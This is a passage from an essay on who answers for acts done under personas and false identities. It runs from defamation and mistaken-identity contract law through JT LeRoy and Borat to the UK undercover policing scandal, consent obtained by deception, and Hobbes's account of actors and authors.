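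The families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut sued Alex Jones for defamation there and in Texas. Jones had told his audience that the 2012 massacre, in which a gunman killed twenty children and six adults, was a hoax, and people who believed him harassed the parents. In 2021 judges in both states held him liable by default because he had failed to hand over evidence, so neither court had to rule on whether he had been speaking as a character. In 2022 juries awarded about $49 million in Texas and $965 million in Connecticut, where the judge added another $473 million. A Connecticut appeals court later removed $150 million, and in October 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's appeal.

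While Jones was testifying in Texas, Judge Maya Guerra Gamble reminded him that he had to tell the truth and that "this is not your show".

The character argument would probably have hurt him even if a court had considered it. In American law, a defamation claim is stronger if the speaker knew that what he said was false or didn't care whether it was. A speaker who says that only his character believed in the hoax comes close to admitting that he published it without believing it himself.

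A broadcaster can do better by arguing about what its audience understood than by saying that someone else spoke. In 2020 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim against Fox News over remarks by its presenter Tucker Carlson, partly because reasonable viewers would take his show as exaggerated commentary, not literal fact.

### Saying something by means of a persona

It may seem too generous to let authors deny even that they hold the claims their personas make, since authors don't pick their personas at random. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift invented a public-spirited economist who recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, and Swift clearly used him to say something. According to this objection, an author who builds a persona in order to say something has said it.

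I think the best reply accepts this but denies that what the author says must be what the persona says.

In "A Modest Proposal", Swift was saying that landlords and politicians already treated the Irish poor like livestock. The economist who narrates it doesn't believe this and thinks he is helping.

To find out which claims an author has made, we can ask whether the persona would still have its intended effect if the audience knew that the author disagreed with it. Swift's economist has that effect only on readers who realise that Swift is appalled by him. The Infowars broadcasts about Sandy Hook depended on viewers believing that Jones meant what he said, because viewers who thought he was acting, as Nicholson was, would have had no reason to harass anyone. The persona's claim was therefore also Jones's, even if he privately disbelieved it.

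The objection seems to apply to some of Kierkegaard's pseudonymous books more than others. In an 1850 entry in *Journalen NB20*, he again refused to identify himself with the pseudonyms. He described their purpose as "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, because they were meant to help readers arrive at their own views. William and the seducer can do that for a reader who knows that Kierkegaard agrees with neither. But he also admitted that he had not seen this purpose from the start, and that the books had partly been a way of emptying himself out as a poet, which suggests that some of what the pseudonyms said had once been his own view. The argument of *The Concept of Anxiety* would have worked just as well under his own name, which he cut off the title page, so the objection seems right about that book.

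## Contracts signed under an assumed name

Kierkegaard accepted legal responsibility for books he had published under pseudonyms. Someone who signs a contract under an invented name is usually legally responsible for it, whether he accepts this or not. If HN333, the undercover officer who rented a bedsit, signed a lease in his cover name, he was the tenant and owed the rent. A name in a contract identifies a party, and both he and the landlord were using the cover name to refer to the man who signed.

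Without the rule that a person is bound by a contract he signs under an assumed name, a man could sign as Smith, keep the goods if they turned out well, and deny being Smith if they didn't.

The harder cases are those in which the other party would never have agreed if he had known who was signing. The court must decide whether he dealt with the person in front of him or with the person whose name he heard. The con artist has usually disappeared by then, so the answer matters most to a third person who has bought the goods from him in good faith.

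### Void and voidable

If a contract is *void*, it never existed. The seller still owns the goods, so anyone who buys them from the con artist must return them or pay their value, even if he bought them honestly. If a contract is *voidable*, it is valid until the deceived party cancels it. The con artist owns the goods until then, and someone who buys them from him in good faith before the cancellation can keep them.

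The seller may cancel the sale before the con artist resells the goods. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965), a man who had taken a worthless cheque for his car told the police and the Automobile Association the next day. The Court of Appeal held that this was enough to cancel the sale, although he had no way of telling the con artist.

English judges traditionally made the outcome depend on what the con artist had lied about. Lord Nicholls explained the distinction in *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), a case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. If a buyer lies about his wealth, the seller is mistaken about his attributes, and the contract is voidable. If the buyer claims to be someone else who is known to be wealthy, the seller is mistaken about his identity, and the contract may be void. Lord Nicholls doubted that the difference was real, since the buyer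 tells either lie to get credit he doesn't deserve.

### Orders by post

In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a man called Blenkarn rented a room at 37 Wood Street in London, the same street where a respected firm, Blenkiron & Son, traded. According to E-Law Resources' *Cundy v Lindsey (1878) 3 App Cas 459*, Blenkarn ordered handkerchiefs by letter and disguised his signature to look like "Blenkiron". The linen manufacturers, Lindsay & Co, sent 250 dozen on credit. Blenkarn never paid for the handkerchiefs and sold them to buyers including Cundy, who knew nothing of the fraud.

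The House of Lords held that Lindsay had no contract with Blenkarn. Lindsay had meant to deal with Blenkiron and had never heard of Blenkarn, so it could not have agreed to sell him anything. Cundy had to pay Lindsay for the handkerchiefs.

The fraud in *King's Norton Metal Co v Edridge, Merrett & Co* (1897) looks much the same. A man called Wallis ordered brass rivet wire on "Hallam & Co" letterhead that showed a large factory and listed several depots. He had no factory, and Hallam & Co was only a name he used. He sold the wire without paying for it. This time the manufacturer lost. The Court of Appeal held that the manufacturer had contracted with the writer of the letters, whoever he was, because there was no other Hallam & Co that it could have had in mind.

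Because Wallis had invented his name, he was the only possible other party to the contract. Blenkarn had in effect borrowed someone else's name, which left two possible parties, and the judges in *Cundy* found that the seller had meant to contract with the name's real owner, who knew nothing about the order.

### Buyers in the room

When the parties meet in person, the seller is probably contracting with the person in front of him, even if that person uses an assumed name. For this reason, the jeweller in *Phillips v Brooks* could not recover his ring from a pawnbroker. His customer, a man named North who called himself Sir George Bullough, had pawned it.

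*Ingram v Little* (1961) reached the opposite result. Two sisters were selling a car, and a buyer agreed a price of £717. When he took out a chequebook, one sister told him the deal was off. He then said he was P. G. M. Hutchinson, a businessman, of Stanstead House in Caterham. The other sister went to the post office and found a Hutchinson at that address in the telephone directory, so they took the cheque. It was worthless, and the man, who was not Hutchinson, sold the car to a dealer called Little.

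Two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal held that the sisters had offered their car only to the real Hutchinson, so the man in their house could not accept it. It is hard to see why checking a directory should have let the sisters keep ownership of their car when checking Sir George's address had not let the jeweller keep ownership of his ring. Some judges suggested that the jeweller had agreed to sell before he heard the name, but he let the ring out of the shop only because of the name.

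Lord Justice Devlin dissented. He thought that a court should presume that people mean to deal with the person they are talking to, and that nothing the sisters did displaced this presumption. He also thought it unfair for such a fine point to decide who bore the whole loss when both the sisters and Little were innocent. He suggested that the law should let courts divide the loss between them, but Parliament has never adopted the idea.

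In *Lewis v Averay* (1972), a student named Lewis sold his Mini for £450 to a con artist who claimed to be Richard Greene, the actor who had played Robin Hood on television. When Lewis hesitated to accept a cheque, the man showed him a pass to Pinewood Studios with the buyer's photograph on it. The con artist then sold the car to Averay, another student, for £200. The Court of Appeal let Averay keep it. Lord Denning rejected the distinction between identity and attributes because a man's name is itself one of his attributes. He followed Devlin's presumption instead, and held that Lewis had sold the car to the man in front of him, even though Lewis believed that man was Greene.

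### The stolen licence

The dealings in *Shogun* took place partly in person and partly at a distance. According to Litigation Letter's *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson*, a man went to a car dealer with a driving licence belonging to Durlabh Patel of Leicester and asked to buy a car on hire purchase. The dealer sent Mr Patel's details to Shogun Finance, which checked Mr Patel's credit, found it satisfactory, and told the dealer to release the car. The man sold the car to Norman Hudson and disappeared. Mr Patel knew nothing about any of this.

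Someone who buys a car on hire purchase doesn't own it until he has finished paying, so ordinarily he can't sell it. But under the Hire Purchase Act 1964, a private buyer who doesn't know about the hire purchase agreement can get ownership from the "debtor" under that agreement. Hudson therefore had to show that the man with the licence was the debtor.

The House of Lords decided against him by three to two. The majority held that the parties to a written agreement are identified from the document, and this one gave Mr Patel's name, address and licence. The impostor was therefore not the debtor, and neither was Mr Patel, who had agreed to nothing. The majority accepted a strong presumption like Devlin's for people who meet in person, but the finance company had never met the customer, and the dealer had no power to make the agreement on the company's behalf.

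Lord Nicholls and Lord Millett dissented and wanted to abandon *Cundy*. Lord Nicholls argued that a deceived person still forms an intention, though on a false basis. He imagined a football fan who buys a shirt because the seller falsely says that Bobby Moore wore it in the 1966 World Cup final. The fan wants only the shirt Moore wore, yet everyone agrees that he has contracted to buy the one on offer and may cancel when he learns the truth. Lord Nicholls saw no reason to treat a lie about the buyer differently from a lie about the shirt.

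The majority's account of what the finance company intended is still plausible. The company had never seen the man and decided to lend based entirely on facts about Mr Patel. An invented name would have been useless, because a credit check on it would have found nothing. But the dissent seems fairer to Hudson. He had no way to discover the fraud, while the finance company was in the business of lending money to strangers and could have asked for better proof of identity.

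### The American rule

American courts can usually avoid this inquiry. The Uniform Commercial Code is a set of model rules on trade, and every state except Louisiana has enacted its sales rules, with variations. Under section 2-403, a buyer who receives goods from a seller under a "transaction of purchase" can pass good title to someone who pays for them in good faith, even if the seller was deceived about the buyer's identity or took a cheque that later bounced. An ordinary thief still can't pass good title, because nobody sold him the goods.

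Suppose a dealer in London receives a letter signed "Helen Marsh". Marsh is a real cellist who always pays her bills, but a man called Reed wrote the letter. He orders a £9,000 cello on thirty days' credit and gives an address he has rented. The dealer checks Marsh's credit and sends the cello. Reed sells it to Owen, a student who suspects nothing, for £6,000, and leaves the country.

In England, the contract is void, as in *Cundy*. The dealer can recover the cello or its value from Owen, who has lost £6,000 and can only look for Reed. If this happened in Chicago, Owen would keep the cello and the dealer would have to look for Reed.

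The table shows who ends up with the cello if Reed buys it in other ways, assuming the dealer doesn't cancel the sale before Owen pays.

| How Reed bought the cello | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| By letter, as Helen Marsh | The dealer | Owen |
| By letter, as "Anna Vale", a name he invented | Owen | Owen |
| In the shop, as a real musician, Peter Marsh | Almost certainly Owen, despite *Ingram* | Owen |
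| In the shop, under an invented name | Owen | Owen |

Owen has done the same thing in every row, but in England whether he keeps the cello depends on how Reed introduced himself to somebody Owen has never met. The American rule seems better for this reason, though it is harder on careful dealers.

Suppose Reed, again writing as Helen Marsh, offers to sell the dealer a cello he doesn't have, and the dealer posts a cheque payable to her. Reed signs her name on the back and cashes it. A forged signature would normally transfer nothing, but section 3-404 of the code makes an impostor's signature in the payee's name effective in favour of anyone who pays the cheque in good faith. The dealer therefore bears the loss, as he would if the payee were imaginary. If the bank was careless, he can recover part of his loss from it, which is close to the sharing of losses that Devlin wanted.

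### A novelist who did not exist

The con artists in these cases kept up a false name just long enough to get the goods, but Laura Albert wrote as JT LeRoy for years. She published *Sarah*, a novel about a twelve-year-old male prostitute, under his name in 2000, and readers believed LeRoy had lived a similar life. When LeRoy had to appear in public, Savannah Knoop, a relative of Albert's partner, played him in a wig and sunglasses.

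In a contract she signed as LeRoy, Albert gave the production company Antidote International Films an option to film *Sarah*. Antidote sued after journalists exposed her. It claimed that the contract was void because LeRoy did not exist, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Filmmaker Magazine's *The Trial of JT Leroy*.

That argument would also mean that the wire manufacturer had no contract with Wallis, since Hallam & Co didn't exist either, but it did have one. Antidote had a better complaint in fraud, since a film company might well pay more for a novel if it believes that the author survived something like the events in it. In the older English terms, Antidote was mistaken about the author's attributes, because there was no other JT LeRoy who had written *Sarah* and with whom it could have meant to deal.

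In June 2007, a jury found Albert and a company called Underdogs, Inc. liable for fraudulent inducement and breach of contract, according to the Southern District of New York's *Antidote Intern. Films v. Bloomsbury Pub., PLC* (2007). The jury awarded Antidote $6,500 in punitive damages and $110,000 in compensation, the amount Antidote had paid for the options, according to Filmmaker Magazine's *Antidote Wins JT Leroy Case*. Nobody can breach a void contract, so the finding of breach makes sense only if there was a contract and Albert, not LeRoy, was answerable for it.

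Albert testified that LeRoy had been much more to her than a pen name, and Pessoa might have said the same of Caeiro. But Albert was still the only person Antidote could sue.

The Authors Guild, which represents American authors, filed a brief supporting Albert's appeal against the verdict. Adweek quotes the Guild's complaint that the ruling on breach of contract was inconsistent with the evidence. A pen name alone doesn't defraud a publisher or a film company, which may know the author's real name or not care about it. The problem in Albert's case was the life story attached to the name. The court had already dismissed an earlier part of Antidote's case, which Tushnet (2006), in *Dastar bars all Lanham Act authorship claims, court rules*, describes as an attempt to use federal trademark law against a false claim of authorship. Putting LeRoy's name on the book was therefore legally different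 from using it to sell the film rights.

### The releases for *Borat*

Sacha Baron Cohen's film *Borat* (2006) uses one false identity to get people to sign contracts and then another to make fun of them. Michael Psenicska, who ran a driving school in Maryland, appears in the film teaching Borat, a supposed reporter from Kazakhstan, to drive. His account comes from his lawyer's court filing, Levine's *Complaint* (2007), so it consists of allegations, not findings.

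In May 2005 a man calling himself Todd Lewis telephoned to say that One America Productions was making a documentary about helping foreigners adapt to American life. On the day of filming, the crew arrived an hour and a half late. Lewis got into Psenicska's car and gave him $500 in cash and some papers, which he described as standard. Psenicska was short of time and didn't have his reading glasses, so he signed without reading them. After he signed, Baron Cohen got out of a white limousine, dressed as Borat.

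"Todd Lewis" was really Todd Schulman. In *Defendants' Reply Memorandum of Law*, lawyers Metcalf, Bolger and Strom argued for him, Baron Cohen and the film companies that Psenicska had signed away any complaint about this. In the agreement, which described a "documentary-style" film, Psenicska gave up claims for fraud and acknowledged that he was not relying on anything he had been told about the nature of the film or "the identity of any other Participants". Under New York law, a vague clause saying that the document is the whole agreement doesn't prevent a fraud claim, but a clause disclaiming reliance on the particular statements in dispute generally does.

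Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Psenicska's case and two others in 2008. She held that *Borat* was plainly "documentary-style", which the plaintiffs had disputed, because it told a fictional man's story through real people and events. An appeal court agreed the next year. Loeb & Loeb's *Psenicska v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation* (2009) explains that the plaintiffs could not rely on what the producers had told them because they had disclaimed any such reliance in writing. The targets of the joke were therefore bound by documents they had signed, as the joker himself had been in *Lucy v. Zehmer*.

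The makers of Baron Cohen's later programmes used similar paperwork. *Liable, Naaaht* (Gutterman, 2022) cites a report that Baron Cohen had registered more than twenty bogus production companies with convincing letterheads and websites. Roy Moore, a former judge and Senate candidate from Alabama, signed an agreement with one of these companies, Yerushalayim TV, before an interview with a supposed Israeli security expert. In the agreement, which ArentFox Schiff quotes, Moore disclaimed reliance on statements about other participants' "identity, behavior, or qualifications". The Second Circuit (2022) enforced the agreement against him. His wife, who also sued, had not signed it, so the court rejected her claims on free-speech grounds instead.

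These decisions let the side with the better lawyers make the other side bear the risk of a false identity. An English court would probably have been less willing to enforce the agreements, because English law doesn't allow someone to exclude liability for their own fraud in getting a contract signed. But Psenicska and Moore had each signed an agreement with a production company, not with a character, and that agreement protected Baron Cohen.

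### Invented people and invented companies

When the courts asked who had made a contract, they considered only real parties, and in *Cundy* they rejected both Blenkarn and Blenkiron. No judge suggested that the handkerchiefs had been bought by a third party, a "Blenkiron" of 37 Wood Street who existed only in Blenkarn's letters.

Blenkarn had still acted, even though the contract was void. He wrote the letters and sold the handkerchiefs, and a criminal court convicted him of obtaining them by false pretences. The judges in *Cundy* did not dispute this when they held that he was not a party to a sale. So the courts in these cases take it as given who acted and decide who is bound.

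Some invented names can belong to a party to a contract, though. Underdogs, Inc. handled JT LeRoy's business, and Albert had as much to do with inventing the company as with inventing LeRoy. The jury could find the company liable because it was a registered corporation, which can own money, sign a lease and be sued. LeRoy had readers and a life story, but no legal existence. In England, someone who signs for a company that does not yet exist is normally personally liable.

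A contract signed in a character's name therefore needs a person or company behind it that can take on obligations, but a court doesn't have to identify a single performer. Albert wrote LeRoy's books and Knoop played him in public, but Antidote's claim was against Albert and her company because they had sold it the option. Like LeRoy, Clara, the letting agency's chatbot, can have her name on an agreement but can't be a party to it, whoever is responsible for what the software agreed.

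## Consent given to someone with a false identity

In 2003, Kate Wilson began a relationship with Mark Kennedy, an undercover police officer she knew as Mark Stone. She found out seven years later that he was a policeman and was married. She had agreed to the relationship, but it is disputed whether she agreed to have it with Kennedy or only with the character he was playing.

### Two police units

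The Metropolitan Police ran the Special Demonstration Squad in London from 1968 to 2008. Kennedy belonged to a second unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, which worked mostly outside London from 1999 to 2011. The Undercover Policing Inquiry is examining about 139 undercover officers, according to Holod's *Случайный звонок раскрыл агента под прикрытием* (2026), a Russian report on its hearings.

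Many of the squad's officers took their names from dead children. An officer searched the public registers for a child who had died young and, without asking the parents, built his cover on that child's birth certificate, so that anyone who looked him up would find a real birth. In 2013 Operation Herne, an internal police investigation, reported that officers had certainly or very probably done this for 42 of the squad's 106 known cover identities. When the activist Helen Steel went looking for her vanished boyfriend, John Barker, she found the death certificate of the real John Barker, who had died at the age of eight.

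Bob Lambert, who infiltrated animal rights groups in the 1980s as Bob Robinson, also used a dead boy's surname. As Robinson, he had a son with an activist known as Jacqui and disappeared while the boy was small. In 2012, she learned from a newspaper who he was. The police paid her £425,000 two years later.

*Monica v DPP* (Burnett and Jay 2018) quotes a passage on sex from the squad's internal manual. The passage advised officers to avoid the opposite sex "for as long as possible", but warned that a lack of interest might look suspicious. If an officer had no other option, he was to have "fleeting, disastrous relationships" with people who did not matter to his sources of information.

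### Kate Wilson's case

The 2021 judgment by Boyd and colleagues describes how Kennedy began a relationship with Wilson within four months of going undercover. He wrote her poetry, joined her family's celebrations and shared a house with her in Nottingham. They planned protests together, and she regarded their shared politics as a fundamental part of the relationship. The sexual relationship ended when she moved to Barcelona in February 2005, but they stayed close until his real identity was revealed in October 2010. According to unchallenged evidence, he slept with at least ten other women while undercover.

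The surviving records of Kennedy's supervisors contain no statement that his relationship with Wilson was sexual, but they show that it was very close. In April 2004 a manager approved up to £80 for a used mountain bike for Wilson to ride in Dublin, partly to give the pair "quality time to reinforce bond/relationship". The manager later said he had not meant a sexual relationship. According to an official authorisation from 2006, the operation had used Wilson's reputation and contacts to raise Kennedy's standing among activists.

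In 2015 the police settled claims by seven other women, and Assistant Commissioner Martin Hewitt publicly apologised. He called the relationships a violation of the women's human rights and "an abuse of police power". Wilson received the same apology in 2017, when the police settled her High Court claim without admitting liability. According to Bruce, Versteeg and colleagues, the claim included deceit, assault and battery. Because of the settlement, the High Court never decided whether the deceit had invalidated her consent.

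Wilson then took a human rights claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance. Before the hearing, the police conceded that Kennedy knew he had obtained her consent by fraud, and that she would never have given it if she had known who he was. The tribunal found breaches of five articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and its later order, *Kate Wilson v Commissioner Of Police Of The Metropolis* (2022), sets out the grounds.

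| Right | Main grounds for the breach |
|---|---|
| Freedom from inhuman or degrading treatment (Article 3) | Kennedy deceived Wilson into a long sexual relationship, and the police failed to protect her from that risk |
| Private and family life (Article 8) | The same conduct; the rest of the deployment was also disproportionate |
| Freedom of expression (Article 10) | Officers monitored her, and Kennedy tried to influence what she expressed |
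| Assembly and association (Article 11) | Kennedy influenced her political opinions and her movements |
| Freedom from discrimination (Article 14) | The lack of safeguards harmed women far more than men |

The tribunal found that the officer who supervised Kennedy day to day knew about the sexual relationship, and that the manager above him either knew or turned a blind eye. It did not find that the unit used sex as a deliberate tactic, and thought the truth was closer to "don't ask, don't tell". It awarded Wilson £229,471.96, which did not cover Kennedy's own actions because her civil settlement had already compensated her for them.

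### The Inquiry in 2026

In September 2026 the Undercover Policing Inquiry finished hearing open oral evidence about the Special Demonstration Squad. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police report, probably from 2014 or 2015, that came to light in the last session. The report counted 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 officers, and acknowledged that officers did so both to strengthen their cover and "for their own gratification". It also mentioned women who might unknowingly have had a relationship with an officer, and whom the police had chosen not to tell. The Inquiry has since identified seven more officers. Police Spies Out of Lives, a group that represents the women, says at least 60 were deceived.

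An officer known as HN60 told investigators in 2013, and the Inquiry in 2022, that he had no sexual relationships while undercover. He admitted one in July 2026, after a member of the public saw Steel give evidence and came forward with information. Other evidence may be permanently lost. Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry* reports evidence to the Inquiry that, before it began, police destroyed files on anti-war campaigners, unions and several individuals.

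The Inquiry may not finish. In the summer of 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation on the Inquiry's future. People the officers had spied on boycotted the questionnaire, which they called "rigged", and in November they published their own report. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) presents their suspicion that ministers want to justify closing the Inquiry.

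### Why prosecutors did not charge Jim Boyling

Under human rights law, the state is accountable. In 2018 an English court considered the separate question of whether an officer had committed a sexual offence. The claimant, known as Monica, was an activist with the environmental group Reclaim the Streets. For six months in 1997 she was in a relationship with a man she knew as Jim Sutton, a fellow activist. In 2011 she discovered that he was really Jim Boyling, an officer in the Special Demonstration Squad. Prosecutors decided not to charge him with rape or any lesser offence, and she asked the High Court to overturn their decision.

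Courts very rarely overturn such decisions, but they can correct a prosecutor's mistake about the law. Monica mainly argued that prosecutors had made such a mistake when they concluded that Boyling's deception could not cancel her consent.

The law in force in 1997 did not define consent, so Burnett and Jay reviewed the cases and found that judges had recognised only two kinds of lie that cancel it. One is a lie about the nature of the act, as in *Flattery* (1877), where a man passed off sex as medical treatment. The other is impersonation. In *Dee* (1884), an Irish court held that a man who had pretended to be a woman's husband was guilty of rape. It reasoned that she had agreed to sex with her husband and so had never agreed to this act.

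Later judges mostly refused to go further. In *Clarence* (1888), nine of thirteen judges held that a husband who hid his gonorrhoea from his wife had not assaulted her. In 1994 the Court of Appeal extended the impersonation rule from husbands to regular partners. Six weeks later, in *Linekar*, it held that a man who had sex with a prostitute after falsely promising to pay her had not raped her.

The rule covers a man who passes himself off as somebody the woman already knows. It did not cover Boyling, because Monica knew no other Jim Sutton. It also would not cover an officer who had taken a dead child's name, because the woman had never known the child.

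Monica's barrister, Phillippa Kaufmann, argued that these categories were too narrow for a modern understanding of sexual freedom. She proposed that a lie should cancel consent if it was about something objectively serious and was critical to the woman's decision. A lie about marital status would pass the first part of this test, but a lie about wealth would not. She relied on *Olugboja* (1981), under which juries were to concentrate on the woman's state of mind. Burnett and Jay replied that *Olugboja* concerned intimidation, and that nobody in that case had considered fraud.

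The Sexual Offences Act 2003 defines consent as agreement by choice, with the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Courts applying this definition have accepted that a man can negate a woman's consent by secretly not using a condom she insisted on, or by promising to withdraw when he never intends to. In *McNally v Regina* (2013), the defendant, whom the court treated as female, had pretended to be a boy. The Court of Appeal held that this deception had removed the complainant's freedom to choose, because on "any common-sense view" the sexual nature of the acts was different.

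Burnett and Jay read these later cases as concerning lies closely connected with the sexual act, or so fundamental that they amount to impersonation. They put Boyling's lies about his job and beliefs among the broad circumstances surrounding the act. They thought that ruling that such lies also invalidate consent would take a "leap" that only Parliament could make. They pointed out that this change would turn almost every bigamist into a rapist.

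Their worry about where to draw the line is reasonable, but *McNally* does not fit their reading well. The court in that case rejected the idea that a lie must concern a feature of the offence, and relied on common sense instead. Many people using common sense would place "he is a policeman who is spying on you" much nearer to the lie in *McNally* than to a lie about money. Ewart, a paralegal at the Centre for Women's Justice, reports that Monica's lawyers thought the judgment restricted the law unnecessarily and stressed that undercover officers had fabricated their entire identities.

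Two other offences were possible. One was procuring sex by false pretences, which was a crime until 2004. The prosecutor thought that Boyling's pretence had only brought the couple together and that mutual attraction had led to the sex. The other was misconduct in public office, which requires a wilful and serious abuse of the public's trust. She thought a jury would probably accept that Boyling had genuine feelings for Monica and had no source of advice outside his own squad. The High Court held that she was entitled to take these views, which did not require it to agree with them, and the decision not to prosecute stood. In July 2023, a police disciplinary tribunal found Boyling guilty of gross misconduct.

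In *R v Lawrance* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning under the 2003 Act. A woman had agreed to unprotected sex after a man falsely told her he had had a vasectomy, and she became pregnant. The court quashed his convictions for rape because the lie concerned the risks of the act and not its physical performance. It held that consent does not fail just because the woman would have refused had she known the truth, and it listed lies about political views and employment among those that do not invalidate consent. The result is hard to reconcile with the condom cases, at least for a woman who wants to avoid pregnancy, because a lie about a vasectomy exposes her to the same risk as a lie about a condom.

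### The man or the character

If Wilson consented only to a relationship with the character Mark Stone, then Kennedy, like the man in *Dee*, never had her consent. If she consented to a relationship with the man in front of her, then Kennedy had her consent, although he got it by fraud.

There is a case for each answer. Wilson shared a home with this man for months, and when she spoke of "Mark" she meant him, because there was nobody else she could have meant. But she thought she was with a man who was single, shared her politics and wanted what she wanted, and the man she lived with did not fit that description.

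Anscombe's point about descriptions applies to consent as well as to intention, since someone can be willing to do something under one description and unwilling under another. Wilson was willing to sleep with the man she called Mark, but not with a policeman who was reporting on her friends. Since these were the same man and the same acts, it is more useful to ask which facts about the other person someone must know for her consent to count than to ask whom she consented to.

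The philosopher Tom Dougherty gives a demanding answer in "Sex, Lies, and Consent" (2013). He opposes the common view that it is only a minor wrong to get sex by lying about, say, one's profession. He calls a fact a *deal breaker* if it would make the other person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. His argument runs:

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent.
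2. Someone deceived about a deal breaker has not validly consented to the sex that takes place.
3. So it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex by hiding a deal breaker.

The second step needs the most defence. Dougherty argues that each of us controls which rights we give up, so our consent covers only what we mean to allow. For example, if a woman lends a friend her flat on the understanding that he won't hold a party there, she has not allowed a party. Her condition holds even if other people find it silly, because the flat is hers, and she has an even stronger claim over her own body. The argument concerns morality, and someone could accept it without wanting every such lie to be a crime.

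On this view, Kennedy did not have Wilson's valid consent, because the police conceded that his real identity was a deal breaker for her. Monica said she would never have entered a relationship with Boyling had she known the truth. Dougherty can reach this result without supposing that the women consented to somebody else, because each consented to the officer himself, on terms that he knew he did not meet.

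Neil Manson replied in "How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex" (2017) that Dougherty had not shown that hiding a deal breaker invalidates consent. One reason to share his doubt is that what people agree to differs from what leads them to agree. Suppose the woman lends her friend her flat without conditions, but only because she wrongly thinks he votes as she does. She would have refused had she known, yet it sounds odd to call him a trespasser. If he lied about his vote to get the keys, he has wronged her, but perhaps in some way other than trespassing.

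Wilson's case seems closer to consent with an unmet condition than to consent given for a mistaken reason. She and Kennedy spent much of their time together organising protests, so the politics he was faking were part of the relationship.

Hugh Lazenby and Iason Gabriel offer a different limit in "Permissible Secrets" (2018). They think people are generally entitled to know about deal breakers, unless their partner has a strong enough interest in privacy. This exception protects someone whose partner would leave on learning about a painful part of their past. An undercover officer might claim the same protection, since exposure could put him in danger. But Kennedy could have kept his secret by not sleeping with the people he was deceiving, whereas someone with a painful past might have to give up intimacy with everyone to keep theirs.

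Kennedy's conduct is also not a clean test of Dougherty's theory, because it was wrong in many other ways. He kept up the deception for years with the help of a team of police officers, while a man who lies about his job to a stranger in a bar has no such support. Someone who thinks Dougherty is too severe on the man in the bar can still agree that Kennedy gravely wronged Wilson.

### Part of the role, or real feeling

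An officer might argue in his defence that the relationship was part of the role. Mark Stone was a single man among young activists, and it would have been odd for him never to have a girlfriend. The squad's manual partly supports this argument.

The defence fails because acts done in character still happen, just as an actor who smokes on stage still inhales smoke. Kennedy and Wilson really had sex and shared a home, and what Wilson felt when she found out was real. The defence also makes Kennedy's position worse. If he slept with Wilson to maintain his cover, he deliberately used her to deceive other people, and the police conceded that using sex to obtain intelligence was out of all proportion to any legitimate aim.

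He might say instead that his feelings were real, as Kennedy did after his exposure when speaking of another of the women, known as Lisa. But if he acted out of love, he acted for his own reasons and can no longer attribute the relationship to Mark Stone. An officer may well have had both motives at once, but neither is a good excuse, even when combined with the other.

The women mostly deny that the feelings were real. In February 2026, Monica told the Inquiry that Boyling had used "mirroring", a trained technique, to make her feel safe after her mother's death. The Justice Gap's *Campaigner describes ‘profound violation’ and deception by undercover officer* also reports her account that he staged a dramatic argument so that he could leave their flat, while she begged him on her knees to stay. She called what happened to her "state rape". The High Court had said that the relationship grew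 slowly through mutual attraction and that Monica began and ended it. Both accounts of her feelings in 1997 could be true, because mirroring is meant to produce attraction.

Another officer, Carlo Soracchi, took a woman known as Lindsey to Venice at public expense. Libertatea's *Un ofițer sub acoperire a folosit bani publici pentru o escapadă romantică*, a Romanian report of her evidence, says that she felt loved at the time and now thinks he lied about loving her. Soracchi said in a written statement that his unit authorised the trip so that British socialists could talk to Italian ones. According to Lindsey, they met no activists there and were apart for only twenty minutes. If she is right, he was only pretending to work, at least for those three days.

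Helen Steel's boyfriend was an undercover officer called John Dines. He kept disappearing and coming back to profess his love, until he left for good in 1992. She was still looking for him ten years later. IBTimes UK's *Undercover Officer Who Posed as Helen Steel's Boyfriend Was Living Nearby* reports that when senior officers feared she was close to finding him in New Zealand, they approved about £2.5 million to move him to Australia.

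The officer Mark Jenner admitted that his behaviour had been "cunning" and "cruel", and explained it by saying "I was offered sex and I took it", without claiming love or duty as a motive, according to The Justice Gap's *Undercover policing inquiry hears MI5 and anti-union bodies collaborated with ‘spycops’*.

It may be impossible to establish what the other officers felt. Someone whose job is to seem sincere will find it hard to prove that he was, and after several years he may not be sure himself. In their apology to Wilson, the police said that whether any officer's feelings were genuine was "entirely irrelevant". The prosecutor in Monica's case had given Boyling's feelings considerable weight, but she was asking what he had intended, and feelings are some evidence of intent. They don't show whether a woman consented, because consent depends on what she knew and chose, and Monica did not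 know that Boyling was a policeman.

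## Cover identities and the acts of states

The Metropolitan Police compensated Kate Wilson for what Mark Kennedy did as Mark Stone, because he was working for the police at the time. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used vocabulary from the theatre to explain how one party can answer for another's acts.

### Hobbes's actors and authors

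Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing somebody else's. He calls someone who acts for himself a natural person, and someone who represents another an artificial or "feigned" one. He notes that the Latin word *persona* meant an actor's disguise, and sometimes just the mask. He uses "actor" for anyone who represents another, such as an attorney or a deputy. The *author* is whoever owns the actor's words and actions, much as people own goods, and *authority* is the right to act that the author gives.

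If an actor makes an agreement under an author's authority, it binds the author as though he had made it himself, but only as far as that authority goes. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

Hobbes also discusses figments of the imagination, such as heathen gods. A state could appoint officers to represent a god, and the god could then hold property in its own name. But the god could not be an author, "for an idol is nothing", and the officers' authority came from the state. Mark Stone was rather like one of these gods, in that he had a passport, bank cards and a flat but did not authorise anything.

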